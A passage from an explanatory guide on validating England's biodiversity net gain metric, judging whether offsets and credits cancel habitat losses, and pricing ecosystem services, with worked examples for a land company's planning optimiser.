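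Error rates may be lower in a real field. Many respondents answered "don't know" to at least one question, usually because they wanted to visit the site, and the analysis left those assessments out. One expert also set the "correct" answers and other experts checked them, but they could not agree whether the better patch of scrub was in good or moderate condition. On the other hand, ecologists the team interviewed described pressures that an online test doesn't include, such as too little time on site and surveys outside the best season.

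The team also simulated 10,000 parcels that ecologists surveyed twice. With the error rates from the test, both types of grassland could appear to gain more than 10% on average even though they had been in good condition all along. This happens because an error in the first survey raises the score by a larger percentage than the same error in the second survey lowers it. Wrongly recording "moderate" instead of "good" produces a 50% rise if the first ecologist does it, but only a 33% fall if the second does. Recording "poor" instead of "good" produces a 200% rise or a 67% fall.

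This bias comes from averaging the percentages of separate parcels. If a company adds up the units of many parcels before calculating the percentage, errors that are equally common in both surveys tend to cancel out. The bias should therefore be smaller for a large site with many parcels than for a single field.

An optimiser can bring the bias back by choosing sites that were scored wrongly. Suppose it is choosing grasslands to buy and improve from a list, and surveyors have wrongly recorded a fifth of the good ones as moderate. Those sites appear to offer an easy 50% gain, so the optimiser buys them. A later survey correctly records them as good, and the company gets credit for an improvement that never happened.

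### Four answers for the same eight sites

The score can change even when everyone agrees about the land. *Apples and pears* (Ashdown, 2026) describes a dispute over Temple Island in Bristol, where the city council cleared a rare habitat in 2024. To make up for the loss, the council plans to turn eight areas of grass in its parks into lowland meadow.

The council's consultants calculated the loss in 2022 with version 3.1 of the metric. In August 2026 the council submitted a new calculation that used the current statutory version. Ashdown started from the old calculation and applied three rule changes one after another, which gave four answers:

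| Rules | Units lost at Temple Island | Units gained in the parks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 | 19.32 | 19.50 | 0.9% |
| Lower strategic significance for the lost habitat | 17.56 | 19.50 | 11% |
| Also lower significance for the parks' existing grass | 17.56 | 22.47 | 28% |
| Also "good" instead of "moderate" condition for the new meadows | 17.56 | about 28 | nearly 61% |

The net gain is the units gained minus the units lost, as a percentage of the units lost. Because the gains and losses in version 3.1 are almost equal, a modest change to either has a large effect on the result. Removing a 1.10 multiplier from the lost habitat takes the scheme past the 10% target.

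The first two changes come from a rule that gives all existing habitat the lowest strategic significance once an area has a nature recovery strategy. Salamanca Leon and colleagues explain that this encourages developers to create or improve habitat that supports local priorities. But the council therefore applies a low multiplier to the parks' existing grass, whose value it subtracts, and a high one to the improved meadow. This difference accounts for almost 17 percentage points of the gain, so the score combines a measurement of habitat with an incentive.

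The third change comes from an error check that blocks any fall in condition. Most of the existing grass is already in good condition, so the calculation has to assume the meadows will be in good condition too, although the target in the council's own management plan is only moderate.

The percentages come from Ashdown, a critic of the council. Open Council Network's *Temple Island Enabling Works project purchase of Biodiversity Units* (2025) records a council decision of March 2025, which confirms that construction work at Temple Island caused a loss of biodiversity and that the council chose to buy units elsewhere. The decision concerns separate works, so it does not confirm the figures for the eight meadows.

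Natural England, the government agency that developed the metric, had advised users not to switch versions mid-project and warned in its guide to version 3.1 that units from different versions are not comparable. A company should settle on one version before it runs a search. If the optimiser can choose between versions, it will pick whichever gives the largest gain in units, and that gain may include no extra habitat.

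### Reasons to keep using the score

The metric is much cheaper than a thorough wildlife survey. Duffus and colleagues needed 252 trap catches and laboratory DNA analysis to study 22 parcels for one season, and they covered only invertebrates on the ground. Few developers could survey every group of species this thoroughly on every site.

The score can also be checked. Ashdown could work out the effect of each rule because the rules and unit values were available. If the council had relied on an expert's overall impression, Ashdown would have had no calculation to check. Marshall and colleagues note that governments have made such metrics more prescriptive partly because outcomes were poor when the metrics were only advisory, and because local regulators often could not evaluate developers' claims themselves.

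Natural England gave up some detail to make the score easier to use. Version 2.0 had a multiplier for connectivity, meaning how well a site links to other habitat, which matters to animals that cannot travel far. Natural England removed the multiplier because users found it difficult to apply.

The metric's defenders can also point to its repeatability, which is only partial. The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but two ecologists may supply different inputs. Salamanca Leon and colleagues suggest better training, clearer checklists and perhaps AI analysis of drone or satellite images, with ecologists checking the results. Such a system could make the scores more consistent without making them more valid, because if the checklist is wrong about thistles, the software will repeat the mistake in every field.

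None of these teams wants to abandon the metric. Salamanca Leon and colleagues stress that it is only one part of the BNG rules, and they expect those rules to produce better outcomes than earlier law did. Duffus and colleagues want developers to use it alongside species surveys, which could identify a low-scoring field full of rare insects. They also warned in 2025 that proposed planning reforms would move England away from collecting species data.

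### How to validate a habitat score before optimising it

The land company needs to know whether it can use the score to choose between plans for its own estate. It can practise the analysis on the scores and species records behind Marshall and colleagues' study, which are in *A database of Defra statutory biodiversity metric unit values* (2024). It should then carry out its own test. The same steps work for other habitat scores.

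1. Decide what the score should predict, and how well. "It should reflect biodiversity" is too vague to test. "Of two fields, the one with more units per hectare should have more breeding bird species at least 70% of the time" is a claim that a survey can contradict.
2. Run the optimiser once as a trial and see what it favours. Nobody can survey a meadow that doesn't exist yet, but an ecologist can survey similar meadows that other landowners created ten years ago. Marshall and colleagues did not test created habitat, so their results can't fill this gap. The sample should also include the low-scoring land where the optimiser wants to build.
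3. Choose the number of sites before the fieldwork starts. As a rough guide from the table above, about 22 sites give a good chance of detecting a relationship that gets 70% of pairs right, and about 85 sites are needed for one that gets 60% right. If the estate is too small, the company can include neighbouring land. Repeat visits make each site's data more reliable, but they don't replace extra sites.
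4. Ask two ecologists to judge the condition of every parcel separately, before either sees the species records. This shows how often the score changes with the assessor.
5. Survey several groups of species at different times of year. Duffus and colleagues found large differences between months in the same season. Plants alone are not enough, because information about plants already influences the score.
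6. Report how strong the relationship is, how uncertain that estimate is, and how much wildlife varies among parcels with the same score. A p-value alone will not tell the company whether the score is useful.
7. Go back to the parcels where the score was most wrong. If the low-scoring ones with rich wildlife all have bare ground, for example, the company can add a rule that protects bare ground.
8. Change the condition ratings at random, as often as the two ecologists disagreed, and run the search again. Repeat this many times. If a different plan keeps winning, the score is not precise enough to choose between the leading plans.

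The company should decide before the survey what it will do with each possible result. If the score predicts plants but not birds, the company can use the score for plants and set a separate limit for birds. If the result is inconclusive, the company still has to meet the 10% rule, so it can keep the score as a constraint on every plan. It then has no reason to have the optimiser maximise the score, and it can use species surveys to choose among the plans that pass.

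## Deciding whether an offset can cancel a loss

The land company can build on a meadow and make its 10% gain outside the estate by paying another landowner to create habitat. The new habitat is an offset, a gain for nature in one place that counts against a loss in another. At least 37 countries have laws that require or allow offsets for some kinds of damage, according to *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* by Maron, von Hase and colleagues.

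An optimiser that is allowed to buy offset units can choose to build almost anywhere, as long as the budget covers them. So the company needs to know when a unit replaces what the building work destroys.

### Steps from a loss to a replacement

An offset cancels a loss only if it passes every one of these steps:

1. Avoid the harm. Planners are supposed to avoid damage where they can, reduce what they can't avoid, repair the site, and use offsets only for what remains. This order is called the mitigation hierarchy.
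2. Measure the loss. The gain has to go to the same species or habitats that suffer the loss. If nobody counted the skylarks on the meadow, nobody can show that the offset replaced them.
3. Set the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the offset. The benefit is the difference between that and what happens with the offset.
4. Create the gain. The work has to deal with whatever is holding the species back, and often nobody knows what that is. Maron and colleagues treat such ignorance as a strong reason to avoid the damage instead. Research or captive breeding alone doesn't qualify as an offset.
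5. Keep the gain for as long as the loss lasts. Houses are usually permanent, but the English rule requires only 30 years.
6. Enforce the agreement. A University of Exeter paper on Britain's nature markets lists a lack of robust regulatory oversight among their problems.

The risks compound. If the counterfactual being right, the habitat developing and the habitat lasting each have an independent 80% chance, the offset has only a 51% chance of meeting all three conditions.

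### How an assumed decline becomes a gain

Some offsets restore damaged habitat. Others, called averted-loss offsets, protect habitat that already exists, and their gain depends entirely on the counterfactual.

Suppose the company destroys habitat worth 10 units and offers to protect a neighbour's wood worth 40 units. It claims that the wood had a 25% chance of being destroyed. By that estimate, protecting the wood saves 0.25 × 40 = 10 units on average, which offsets the loss. But the deal creates no new habitat, so the total across the two sites falls from 50 units to 40. If the wood was never in danger, protecting it saves nothing and the company has caused a net loss of 10 units.

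The assumed risk also determines how much the company has to protect:

| Assumed chance of destruction | Habitat to protect for a 10-unit loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 200 units |
| 10% | 100 units |
| 25% | 40 units |
| 50% | 20 units |

Raising the assumed risk of loss from 5% to 50% cuts the obligation by nine-tenths. Maron and colleagues point out that this gives developers an incentive to exaggerate the risk. They would base the counterfactual on what has recently happened to comparable sites, but find that offset schemes often fail to set it properly.

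Even an accurate estimate of the risk can produce a false gain. Suppose the wood really had a 50% chance of being destroyed, but the law would have made whoever destroyed it pay for a full offset. Protecting the wood then adds nothing overall, because the offset would have made up for its loss.

Some governments have written averted losses into their formulas. Under the 2017 policy in New South Wales, Australia, a site declining because of invasive species or climate change could earn gains for the decline that good management would avoid. *A quantitative framework for evaluating the impact of biodiversity* explains that vegetation in good condition could also earn a "security benefit score" if nobody was already obliged to conserve it. That score reflects a real benefit only if someone was likely to damage the vegetation. *Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset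 policy* reports earlier research suggesting that neighbouring Victoria's policy overestimated averted losses and so allowed more development for the same offset.

### The same project under different formulas

The deal over the neighbour's wood causes no net loss when compared with the decline expected without the deal, but it does cause one when the total afterwards is compared with the total before. England, South Africa and Australia's Northern Territory use the before-and-after test, so an English developer can't claim a gain just for protecting a wood. The developer has to create habitat or improve the condition of existing habitat.

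The before-and-after test removes one source of false gains but leaves another. Suppose a field is worth 10 units and its owner already plans to graze it less, which would raise it to 14. With the company's money, it reaches 16. The company gets credit for 6 units under this test, although its money added only 2. It would also get no credit for saving a heath that really is disappearing, which might be the best use of the money.

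Small changes within one formula can also decide whether a project passes, as at Temple Island.

*Systematic Nature Positive Markets* (Bush et al., 2023) proposes a different unit of exchange, irreplaceability, a measure of how much a conservation target depends on a particular site. Suppose a region needs three ponds with a rare newt. If it has only three, each is completely irreplaceable and no offset can make up for losing one. If it has ten, developers may be able to offset the loss of some. In ecological modelling, trading by irreplaceability achieved no net loss, or even a net gain, depending on the targets, while simpler offset metrics did not guarantee either. It also reduced developers' costs. The result still depends on choosing sensible targets, because a species without a target adds nothing to a site's irreplaceability.

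### What happened at offset sites

Researchers have checked few offsets against a credible counterfactual. Maron and colleagues found that most assessments of offset sites describe the evidence as very limited. Even the large American database of wetland offsets is missing files, and its data vary in quality.

The better evaluations suggest that restoration works more often than averted loss. Averted-loss offsets produced no additional gain in New South Wales and little in Victoria, whereas offsets that aimed to increase vegetation where there was little did produce an additional gain. The Victorian evaluation covered woody vegetation from 2008 to 2018, and estimated what would have happened without the offsets partly from land with similar physical features. It included 2,702 hectares of averted-loss offsets and 501 hectares of regeneration, so most of the land was in the less effective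 group.

In the United States, most of the wetland area that offset schemes created would probably not have existed without them. But researchers could not assess the quality of those wetlands, and area is only a proxy for what a wetland does. Some Californian sites that sold offsets for threatened species may even have prevented improvements.

Offsets often miss their own targets, but Maron and colleagues argue that these failures are unusually visible because offsets have explicit numerical goals. The results of other conservation methods also vary, and few promise to replace a stated amount of habitat. This is a good reason to compare offsets with the realistic alternatives, but a wetland that an offset fails to replace is still lost.

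In England, BNG is too new for anyone to know whether its habitats will last 30 years. Defra, the environment department, expects it to prevent the loss of 6,000 to 10,000 hectares of habitat a year, according to its April 2026 blog post *Biodiversity Net Gain*. That forecast depends on how many developments the rule covers and whether developers comply.

About 86% of applications claimed an exemption from the rule in its first year, according to *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) by the RSPB, a bird conservation charity. More than half of all cases used the exemption for developments that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat or 5 metres of hedgerow. The RSPB says developers widely abuse this exemption because they can declare for themselves that they qualify. The percentages alone don't prove abuse, since many applications really are tiny. But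 with so many exemptions claimed, a study of completed gain plans would miss most applications, including any that should have had a plan and didn't.

### Losses that have no substitute

All these tests assume that a large enough gain somewhere could make up for the loss. Ghijselinck (2026) challenges this assumption in *Why nature cannot be replaced*. Giving two sites the same score doesn't establish that one can replace the other. To make them exchangeable, someone has to reduce the many ways people value nature to measurable benefits, and then reduce complicated ecosystems to a few indicators.

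Suppose the estate includes a wood where the villagers have walked for generations. A new wood 30 kilometres away might earn as many units and support as many birds, but it would not be the place they know. A better bird survey couldn't settle a disagreement about whether the new wood makes up for losing that place.

For practical reasons, other losses have no substitute. Maron, Ward and colleagues argue that nobody can plausibly restore some ecosystems and habitat features in time to help the species that need them. If a beetle lives only in hollow oaks that are 300 years old, planting acorns today won't help it this century. Ecologists can test claims like this with evidence about how long habitats take to develop and how far species can move.

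Ghijselinck proposes a "justificatory exit", a point in the assessment where planners stop trying to balance the loss and reconsider the project. Deciding when to use it is difficult. If any resident can declare any field irreplaceable, the developer can't build anything, but if the developer decides, it may never find anything irreplaceable. Still, the proposal corrects a fault in a single net score, which treats every loss as one that a gain elsewhere can offset.

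### Biodiversity credits and the case for a price

A biodiversity credit is a unit of gain for nature that someone can buy. The OECD notes that people use the term inconsistently. In some schemes a credit is the unit in which developers buy offsets, while elsewhere the term covers several other approaches. In its advice for a voluntary market in New Zealand, Landcare Research recommends that buyers not use credits to compensate for losses elsewhere, although it expects much of the demand to come from companies that need to compensate for such losses.

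In *Biodiversity Credits*, Spash and Hache (2026) regard the new credits as redesigned offsets. They criticise the "high integrity" framework promoted by the World Economic Forum, the Biodiversity Credit Alliance and an advisory panel launched by France and Britain. By their account, the framework's central claim is that nature is declining mainly because too little money goes into conservation. They dispute this and argue that credits leave the actual causes of the decline in place and crowd out other policies. They also find serious flaws in the proposed safeguards for ensuring that gains are additional, lasting and properly measured.

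They add that the three organisations are not independent of each other, and that investors' desire for returns can conflict with what nature needs. This gives a buyer good reason to want evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the sale, though it doesn't show that any particular credit is worthless.

Supporters accept many of the past failures but draw a different conclusion. Biodiversity Credit Alliance's *Understanding Biodiversity Credit Metrics* (2026) sets out the aim of a credible market with strong principles that all entrants can apply, and stresses the role of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Bull (2026), in *Nature finance*, is worried that governments are starting to exclude offsets from new environmental policies, and wants to reverse this. The paper's title includes the words "we need (some) offsets", a more modest claim than that every loss can be offset.

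The argument for putting a price on damage to nature is that most of it currently goes uncompensated, even in places with offset laws. An offset requirement makes the developer pay, and Maron and colleagues report evidence that the expected cost sometimes leads developers to avoid damage or cancel a project early. They think that offsets remain necessary because there are few promising alternatives, but that their design and enforcement have to improve.

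The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Suppose a project destroys 10 units and its offset delivers only 5. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the offset reduces the net loss from 10 to 5. If the planners approved the project only because of the offset, the offset increases the net loss from 0 to 5. The company should therefore ask whether the project would go ahead without the offset, because that determines whether an imperfect offset helps or harms. If the optimiser considers building on a meadow only because cheap units are available, the second case applies.

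### BNG law in late 2026

In England the answer also depends on which losses the law requires a developer to replace, and this has changed a lot in 2026. In July the government announced amendments in Defra's post *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), and the official list of exempt developments, *Biodiversity net gain*, now includes the new exemptions.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
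| Exemption for sites of up to 0.2 hectares | In force since 6 August |
| Exemption for temporary developments of up to five years | In force since 6 August |
| End of the exemption for people building their own homes | In force for applications since 6 August |
| Small developments may go straight to off-site units | In force since 6 August |
| At least 10% gain for large infrastructure projects | In force for applications since 2 November |
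| Exemption for housing on brownfield sites of up to 1.5 hectares | Announced on 28 October |
| Larger areas within which off-site units carry no distance penalty | Planned |

The exemptions for small and temporary developments don't apply if the work harms priority habitat, which is any habitat type on an official list. The government wants to reduce the burden on small builders and concentrate on larger developments, which do the most damage. Bristol Tree Forum analysed 505 gain plans from 59 planning authorities and found that the 0.2-hectare exemption excludes roughly half of all development sites from the rule. The share of habitat excluded may be much smaller, because one 20-hectare site covers as much land as a hundred sites of 0.2 hectares.

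Conservation groups object more strongly to the exemption for brownfield (previously developed) land, which can be rich in wildlife. The RSPB cites Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site with 3,200 species. *Bad news for bumblebees in the Budget* (Franklin, 2026) adds that losing many small flower-rich sites can cut the connections that bees need to move through a town. An exemption based on area and previous use applies equally to these sites and to an empty car park.

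The government and the Lifescape Project, a rewilding organisation, also disputed whether councils may ask for more than 10%. In August the government published national planning policies telling councils not to require this in their local plans, and to give no weight to existing requirements above 10%. Lifescape threatened to take the government to court. The government kept the policies but conceded in October that they cannot change the law, and that councils may decide how much weight to give a higher local requirement. The Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* reports that the group therefore doesn't intend to seek a full judicial review. A company should check the local plan before it sets 10% as a constraint.

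The extension to large infrastructure has the opposite effect. Defra's *Biodiversity net gain* (2026), the guidance for these projects, applies the rule down to the low-water mark but not to the sea beyond it. Barclays expects the new buyers to increase competition for a limited supply of units, according to BusinessGreen's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026). Higher prices would encourage some developers to avoid damage and others to look harder for an exemption or a cheaper seller.

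### Which losses an optimiser may trade

The company should decide what is not for sale before it shows the optimiser any prices. It can exclude:

- ancient woodland and other habitat that the law treats as irreplaceable
- habitat that nobody has shown how to restore, or that would take too long to help the species that depend on it
- sites that a conservation target cannot do without, such as one of the last three newt ponds
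- places that matter to people in ways that the score doesn't capture, until someone with the authority to decide has heard from those people.

These exclusions should be limits rather than weights. The optimiser can still report how much profit each one costs, so the company can openly reconsider any that are very expensive.

Even for losses that the company is willing to trade, a single net score doesn't reflect the rule that harm should be avoided first. Suppose moving an access road would cost £60,000 and save 2 units, while 2 off-site units cost £50,000. An optimiser given only the net score will keep the road where it is and buy the units. The company can run the search with and without offsets. The difference in profit is how much more it costs to avoid the damage than to offset it, and a person can then decide whether the damage is unavoidable or only £10,000 cheaper than moving the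 road.

The 0.2-hectare exemption threshold counts all the land inside the planning boundary, including paved areas. Reducing a site from 0.21 hectares to 0.20 removes the whole obligation, so an optimiser that can move the boundary has a strong incentive to do so. The company should fix the boundaries first and count the losses on exempt sites too, even though the law doesn't require it to replace them.

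The remaining problem is which units the optimiser buys. To the software, two units that satisfy the same rules are identical except for their price, so it will choose the cheaper one. Suppose the company has two offers:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Ploughed field to turn into meadow | Meadow that the owner already planned to restore |
| Price per unit | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Share of the gain that is additional | 90% | 30% |
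| Price per additional unit | About £33,000 | About £67,000 |

The optimiser saves £100,000 on 10 units by choosing seller B, but nature gains 3 additional units instead of 9. Seller B can offer the lower price because it was going to do most of the work anyway. Sellers who skimp on maintenance can also undercut careful ones. Some cheap units are good, because land or labour costs less in some places, so a low price is a reason to check units rather than refuse them.

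An optimiser that can search more sellers is more likely to find those whose gains exist mainly on paper. Small developments can now go straight to the off-site market. The planned distance rule would widen the choice further by replacing the boundaries of 337 planning authorities and a set of landscape areas with 48 nature recovery areas, according to Gowling WLG's *Biodiversity net gain three key policy updates*. This could lower costs and make suitable habitat easier to find, but it could also move the replacement farther from the people and animals that lost the original.

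The company can keep two totals for every plan. One uses the statutory units and shows whether the plan is legal. The other counts only the gain that would probably not have happened without the purchase, estimated from the seller's previous plans and the recent history of similar land nearby. The company should require the optimiser to meet a limit on both. If the company can't estimate the second total, it can still buy the units to comply with the law, but it shouldn't claim that they cancelled the loss.

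## Deciding whether to use money values for ecosystem services

The land company's profit is in pounds, so the obvious way to include the harm it does to nature in the same objective is to price that harm. A money value for ecosystem services should reflect what nature's benefits are worth to the people who receive them. The price of an offset unit is unsuitable because it reflects what a landowner charges to create habitat. Published tables give ecosystem service values per hectare per year for marshes, forests and farmland, which an optimiser only has to multiply by area.

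### How researchers price a hectare

For a United Nations-backed study of the economics of nature, van der Ploeg, de Groot and Wang (2010) collected 1,310 of these values in *The TEEB Valuation Database*. Researchers use several methods to produce them:

- Market prices work for goods that people sell. At Muthurajawela, a marsh of 3,068 hectares in Sri Lanka, firewood was worth about $83,000 a year and fishing about $65,000.
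- Avoided cost is the damage that an ecosystem prevents, such as flooding that would otherwise reach a town.
- Replacement cost is the price of an artificial substitute, such as a treatment plant that cleans water as a wetland does.
- Travel cost uses the time and money that visitors spend to reach a place as a sign of what the visit is worth to them.
- House prices show what buyers pay to live near nature. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Valuing New Jersey's Natural Capital* (2007) reports that in four of seven housing markets, homes within 300 feet of a beach sold for $81,000 to $194,000 more than homes farther away.
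- Willingness-to-pay surveys ask people how much they would give to keep or improve a place.

The choice of valuation method can determine how much an ecosystem service appears to be worth. Replacement cost overstates the value of a service if nobody would pay for the substitute. Yet it was used to value flood control at Muthurajawela, which makes up two-thirds of the marsh's total of $7.5 million a year. In a survey on Whangamarino, a wetland in New Zealand, almost three-quarters of the value came from preserving the place, apart from any use of it. Market prices would have captured none of that part. In one coastal study, farmland lowered the price of nearby homes, although residents said in a survey that they would pay a lot to keep it.

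Adding up the results of different methods can also count a benefit twice. If a house costs more because there is good walking nearby, its price already includes some of the value of the recreation that a travel-cost study measures.

### A worked transfer

Most companies won't pay for an original study of one marsh, so they use benefit transfer, which applies a money value estimated in one place to another. The simplest version, a unit transfer, keeps the value per hectare the same. A guide from MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project, describes this as suitable for sites similar enough to need no adjustment.

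Suppose the estate has a 10-hectare marsh above a village of 50 homes. A study elsewhere found that a 100-hectare marsh saves a town of 5,000 homes £200,000 of flood damage a year, which is £2,000 per hectare or £40 per home. The company can transfer either figure:

| What stays the same | Calculation | Value of the estate's marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Value per hectare | 10 × £2,000 | £20,000 a year |
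| Value per home | 50 × £40 | £2,000 a year |

The first figure is ten times the second because the estate has a tenth as much marsh as the original study site, but the village has only a hundredth as many homes. The second figure is more sensible, since the benefit depends on having homes to protect, but it could still be wrong. The village may stand higher above the river, or its marsh may already be full of water when the winter floods arrive. The original study may have covered an unusually wet decade. It also valued a whole marsh, whereas the company may want to drain one corner.

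To compare £2,000 a year with a one-off profit, the company has to choose a discount rate, the annual percentage by which it marks down future money. Dividing a constant annual value by this rate gives its present value, so £2,000 a year is worth about £67,000 today at 3% but only £25,000 at 8%. If draining the marsh would earn £40,000, keeping it is worth more at 3% and draining it is worth more at 8%. *Valuing New Jersey's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital* (Liu, Costanza and colleagues, 2010) gives services worth $11 billion a year a present value of $1.1 trillion at 1% and $138 billion at 8%.

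MARBEFES recommends scaling a transferred value for area and population where appropriate, and reporting it with its assumptions, limitations and confidence intervals. Giving an optimiser only the figure "£20,000" leaves out all of that information.

### How large the errors are

Researchers can test a transfer by doing an original study at the new site and comparing the two values. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, analysed 1,071 such comparisons from 31 studies and found a median error of 39%. Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, reported errors ranging from a few percent to 100% or more. Nobody can observe the true value, so both values in each comparison are estimates, and a small error shows that they agree but not necessarily that either is right.

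Kaul and colleagues found that unit transfers do better between geographically similar places, and that combining several studies tends to help. Function transfers, which put the features of the new site into an equation fitted to earlier studies, do better than unit transfers but still leave a lot unexplained. *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) describes an equation for inland wetlands that used 16 variables and explained about 44% of the variation in value. The valuation method was one of the variables that mattered, so estimated values differ between wetlands partly because researchers used different methods.

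Plummer says in *Assessing benefit transfer for the valuation of ecosystem services* that using a table with one value for every hectare of a land type is a particularly error-prone form of benefit transfer. Liu and colleagues compared their transferred values for New Jersey with estimates from a study of local house prices. For beaches, the transferred value was $42,147 per acre a year, within the house-price range of $31,540 to $43,718. For urban green space, the transferred value was $2,473, while the house-price estimates were more than four times as high, at $10,015 to $11,066.

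The published values for a single type of ecosystem can differ much more than this. Costanza and colleagues summarise 139 estimates for coastal wetlands, meaning tidal marshes and mangroves. The table adds up the services of one hectare, in 2007 dollars adjusted for differences in purchasing power:

| Estimate used for each service | Value per hectare per year |
|---|---|
| Lowest | $300 |
| Median | $12,163 |
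| Mean | $193,845 |
| Highest | $887,828 |

The mean is 16 times the median because a few estimates are extremely high. For example, the 2010 database had four estimates for water purification by coastal wetlands, with a mean of about $34,000. One of them, $120,200, came from a 1974 study of American estuaries that used replacement cost, a method that van der Ploeg and colleagues say tends to overestimate. Without that estimate, the mean would be about $5,200. An optimiser using the mean for all services would give up $190,000 of annual profit to save a hectare of marsh, while one using the median would drain it for an annual profit of $13,000.

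### The 125 trillion dollar estimate

In 1997, Costanza and a group of co-authors multiplied values per hectare by the areas of 16 types of ecosystem and estimated that the world's ecosystem services were worth $33 trillion a year. The 2014 revision put the figure for 2011 at $125 trillion. Some of the difference is inflation, since $33 trillion in 1995 dollars is about $46 trillion in 2007 dollars. Costanza and colleagues separated the other causes by changing the values and the areas one at a time (in trillions of 2007 dollars a year):

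| | 1997 areas | 2011 areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 values per hectare | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| 2011 values per hectare | 145.0 | 124.8 |

New values per hectare account for the whole increase, while changes in area reduced the total. Coral reefs went from about $8,000 per hectare to $352,000 after new studies of storm protection, erosion and recreation. Cropland went from $126 to $5,567, largely because almost no studies of it existed in 1997. Costanza and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more complete research, and expect better methods to raise the total further.

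The bottom row implies that changes in land and sea cover destroyed services worth $20.2 trillion a year, while the top row implies $4.3 trillion. Coral reefs account for $11.9 trillion of the larger figure. Using the median value for reefs instead of the mean would reduce that to about $6.7 trillion. Some of the apparent change in area comes from better maps rather than lost habitat, according to the supplement to the 2014 paper.

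Many economists object to multiplying a value per hectare by the total area. Most valuation studies measure the value of a small change, and the value of a hectare depends on how many others remain. Suppose a town has 100 hectares of marsh and needs 60 to keep its water clean. Draining the first hectare would do the town almost no harm, but once only 60 remain, draining another would put the water supply at risk, so no single value per hectare is right in both cases. The problem is extreme for the whole planet, because people could not survive the loss of all ecosystem services and no finite sum would compensate them. Critics add that people could not pay $125 trillion a year for nature when the world's economic output in 2011 was about $75 trillion.

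Costanza and colleagues reply that their total is an accounting measure that uses "virtual" prices and incomes, not an estimate of the cost of losing everything. National accounts multiply prices by quantities to calculate agriculture's share of the economy, and nobody takes that share to be the cost of ending all farming. They also point out that the total can exceed economic output because many benefits never pass through a market and some of the values in their total don't come from willingness to pay.

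This is a reasonable defence of a number meant to raise awareness, which is the main use Costanza and colleagues claim for it. It doesn't make the values per hectare suitable for choosing between plans, just as you can't work out which farm to close from agriculture's share of the economy. They consider low to medium precision enough for regional land-use planning. That may be true when planners compare a few scenarios, but probably not when an optimiser searches millions of plans.

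### Where the value for urban land came from

The 2014 table lists urban land at $6,661 per hectare a year, tropical forest at $5,382 and temperate forest at $3,137. An optimiser using these values, which Yao rescaled for the Lake Malawi planner, would exploit the difference, because it would gain about $3,500 a year for each hectare of temperate woodland it covered with houses, before counting any profit.

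Costanza and colleagues took the urban value directly from the valuation database, because their main source did not cover cities. The database's only urban values came from a 2007 study of the Catalan coast in Spain, and its entry lists them as benefit transfers, so they originated somewhere else. They match the values that Liu and colleagues give for New Jersey:

| | Recreation | Climate regulation | Water regulation | Total |
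|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey green space, per acre | $2,131 | $336 | $6 | $2,473 |
| The same, per hectare | $5,266 | $830 | $15 | $6,111 |
| Catalan urban land, per hectare | $5,266 | $830 | $15 | $6,111 |
| 2014 table, urban land, per hectare | $5,740 | $905 | $16 | $6,661 |

The last row is the Catalan row plus 9%, which converts 2004 dollars to 2007 dollars. All three parts match, so the Catalan and New Jersey values very likely share a source. But the New Jersey values are for urban green space, such as parks. Liu and colleagues grouped the rest of the state's urban land with barren land and gave it a value of zero. The recreation part, 86% of the total, came from a single study.

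The 2014 table appears to value whole cities, including their roads and car parks, as if they were parks. Costanza and colleagues multiplied this per-hectare value by 352 million hectares of urban land to get $2.3 trillion a year. Two other maps they mention show 31 million and 65 million hectares of urban land worldwide, which would reduce the result to between $0.2 trillion and $0.4 trillion.

Even parks differ too much for a single value to fit them all. Sutton and Anderson (2016), in *Holistic valuation of urban ecosystem services in New York City's Central Park*, estimated what developers would pay for the land and from that derived a value of $25 billion a year, or roughly $73 million per hectare. This is about 11,000 times the 2014 value for urban land.

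A table ranking cities above forests was easy to recognise as odd, but explaining it required consulting four documents and converting from acres. A company that plans to optimise such values should trace at least the ones that could change its decision to their sources. The Ecosystem Services Partnership now maintains a database of more than 6,400 values, which gives the company more studies to choose from, but it still has to read the ones it uses.

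### Whether money can express what nature is worth

Better data would not satisfy everyone. The 2022 assessment of values by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, distinguishes between nature's instrumental value as a means to something people want, its intrinsic value apart from its use to people, and its relational value through people's ties to it, such as attachment to a place. IPBES concluded that governments and businesses have relied too heavily on a narrow set of values, mainly those that markets reflect, and that other ways of valuing nature deserve more weight.

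Money suits instrumental values best. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to keep a wood they never visit, but some will refuse to name a price because they don't think the wood is anyone's to sell. If the researchers record those refusals as zero, the people who object most strongly to selling the wood will lower its estimated value.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues accept that money values are centred on people, subjective and dependent on context, but still call them an essential tool for balanced decisions until economists solve these problems. Costanza and colleagues argue that valuation is unavoidable because every decision that trades nature for something else already values it. An explicit number, they say, at least lets others examine the judgement. They also reject the charge that pricing nature turns it into a commodity, since most ecosystem services are public goods that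 markets handle badly.

The practical case for pricing ecosystem services is that an unpriced service counts as worth nothing, which is literally true for an optimiser that maximises profit alone. But pricing only some services still leaves the rest counted as worth nothing. In New Jersey, Liu and colleagues found peer-reviewed values for only 26% of the combinations of service and land type they wanted to cover, and each gap added nothing to the total. Adding six studies from outside the peer-reviewed literature raised the estimated value of the state's estuaries from $326 million to $5.3 billion a year.

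A limit can protect something without pricing it first. If keeping an old wood costs £80,000 of profit and the company keeps it anyway, the company has judged the wood to be worth at least £80,000. This supports the claim that every choice implies a value, but the company didn't need a survey to make the choice. If it had priced the wood at £50,000 beforehand, the optimiser's plan would have included felling it. Valuing nature is also harder to keep separate from selling it when an optimiser is used, because the optimiser can trade anything that has a price.

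### What official accounts do

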